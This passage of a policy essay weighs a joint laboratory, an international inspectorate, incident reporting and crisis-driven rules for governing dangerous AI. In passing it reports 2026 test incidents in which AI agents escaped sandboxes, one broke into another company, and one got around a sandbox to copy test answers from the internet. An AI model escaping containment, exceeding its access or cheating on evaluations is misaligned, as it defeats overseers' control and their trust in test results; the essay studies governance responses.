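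There is also no agreed unit for measuring a model's dangerous abilities. A sievert, the unit of radiation dose, is the same in every country, and laboratories everywhere can confirm a case of Ebola. But METR's estimates for a single model differed more than tenfold depending on the success rate required. Two member states could read the same results and disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

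People can agree more easily on whether an event happened than on what an AI system can do. Whether an agent made a connection outside its sandbox, or a file of weights left the building, is a yes-or-no question. Nuclear-style triggers should therefore work fairly well for escapes and thefts, provided that someone protects the sensors. They suit capability jumps much less well, because somebody has to interpret the test results.

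### A laboratory, an inspectorate or a crisis first

Supporters of a joint laboratory want several states to work on dangerous models themselves. In an emergency, the members would have staff who already know the model and can read its logs that night, which outside inspectors can rarely do. The laboratory would also train people to supervise companies, which governments often lack the expertise to do.

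A laboratory can supervise only the models it holds. The escapes of 2026 happened in tests of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. InfoCom also lists Meta's Muse Spark, which broke into another company, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which got around a sandbox and copied test answers from the internet. A joint laboratory could have prevented these incidents only by replacing the companies, which the founders of EFAI do not propose. The laboratory's staff could help investigate incidents elsewhere, but only if the companies let them in.

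People who want an international inspectorate first would start with the companies. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for a body to bring national AI safety authorities together. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. States would have to register models and set tripwires, and experts would prepare incident reporting and contingency plans. Over time, the body could verify that states enforced the rules, for example by making access to markets depend on compliance.

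*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) calls for a narrower body that would set standards for containment and keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to report security incidents in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter also calls on developers to start by cutting off internet access for models with hacking ability. By 19 October it had 499 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to InfoCom.

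Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that AI was too complex for anyone to govern what happened in Russia, China and the United States together. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry by treaty.

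The IAEA's history partly supports the sceptics. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that years of routine inspections had missed, largely because those inspections focused on material Iraq had declared. A secret training run or a hidden copy of a model could be harder to find.

These objections are strong against an inspectorate that examines model weights, but much weaker against one that starts with incident reports. The body proposed in the open letter could compare escapes at different laboratories without holding any of their models. Grossi himself favours setting common criteria and working with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, which is close to this approach. The remaining weakness is that a developer could leave its worst incident out of the record.

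Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, argue that lasting international rules usually follow a crisis, and they doubt that governments will agree to much before one. Chernobyl led to the nuclear conventions, the 2008 financial crisis to stricter rules for banks, and WannaCry to stronger national cyber authorities. They think a crisis helps most when it gives existing institutions new power. The IAEA was already there to host the talks in 1986, and the Financial Stability Board, created in 2009, grew out of an earlier forum.

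This is why Chatham House wants agreements drafted before a crisis. Its example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States led the drafting of the amendment, which cuts the use of certain refrigerant gases, years before countries were ready to accept it, so the text was available when they were ready in 2016.

This is a persuasive argument for drafting early, but weaker evidence that a crisis is necessary. A study that starts with well-known crises can show what followed them, but not how often governments cooperated without one. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, almost three decades before Chernobyl. Some crises also produce little. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and it is still not in force.

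An AI emergency may also be less likely than other crises to lead to better rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results when a shock hurts all the major powers in the same way and its cause is clear. An escaped agent might damage one country while others argue about who released it. And if the first large loss of control were permanent, no government could write better rules afterwards.

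Smaller incidents have already prompted some governments to act. Australia began to plan its law after a break-in that its prime minister said had minor consequences for privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. These steps came without a catastrophe, though they do not amount to an international regime.

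For the near future, Chatham House prefers rapid-response teams to a new organisation. It would place the teams in the international network of AI safety institutes and begin with allies that already share intelligence. The teams could start work sooner than an inspectorate and could help a joint laboratory as well as a company. But if the agents in the invented incident had entered a Chinese network, a team of only American allies would have had no agreement giving it access.
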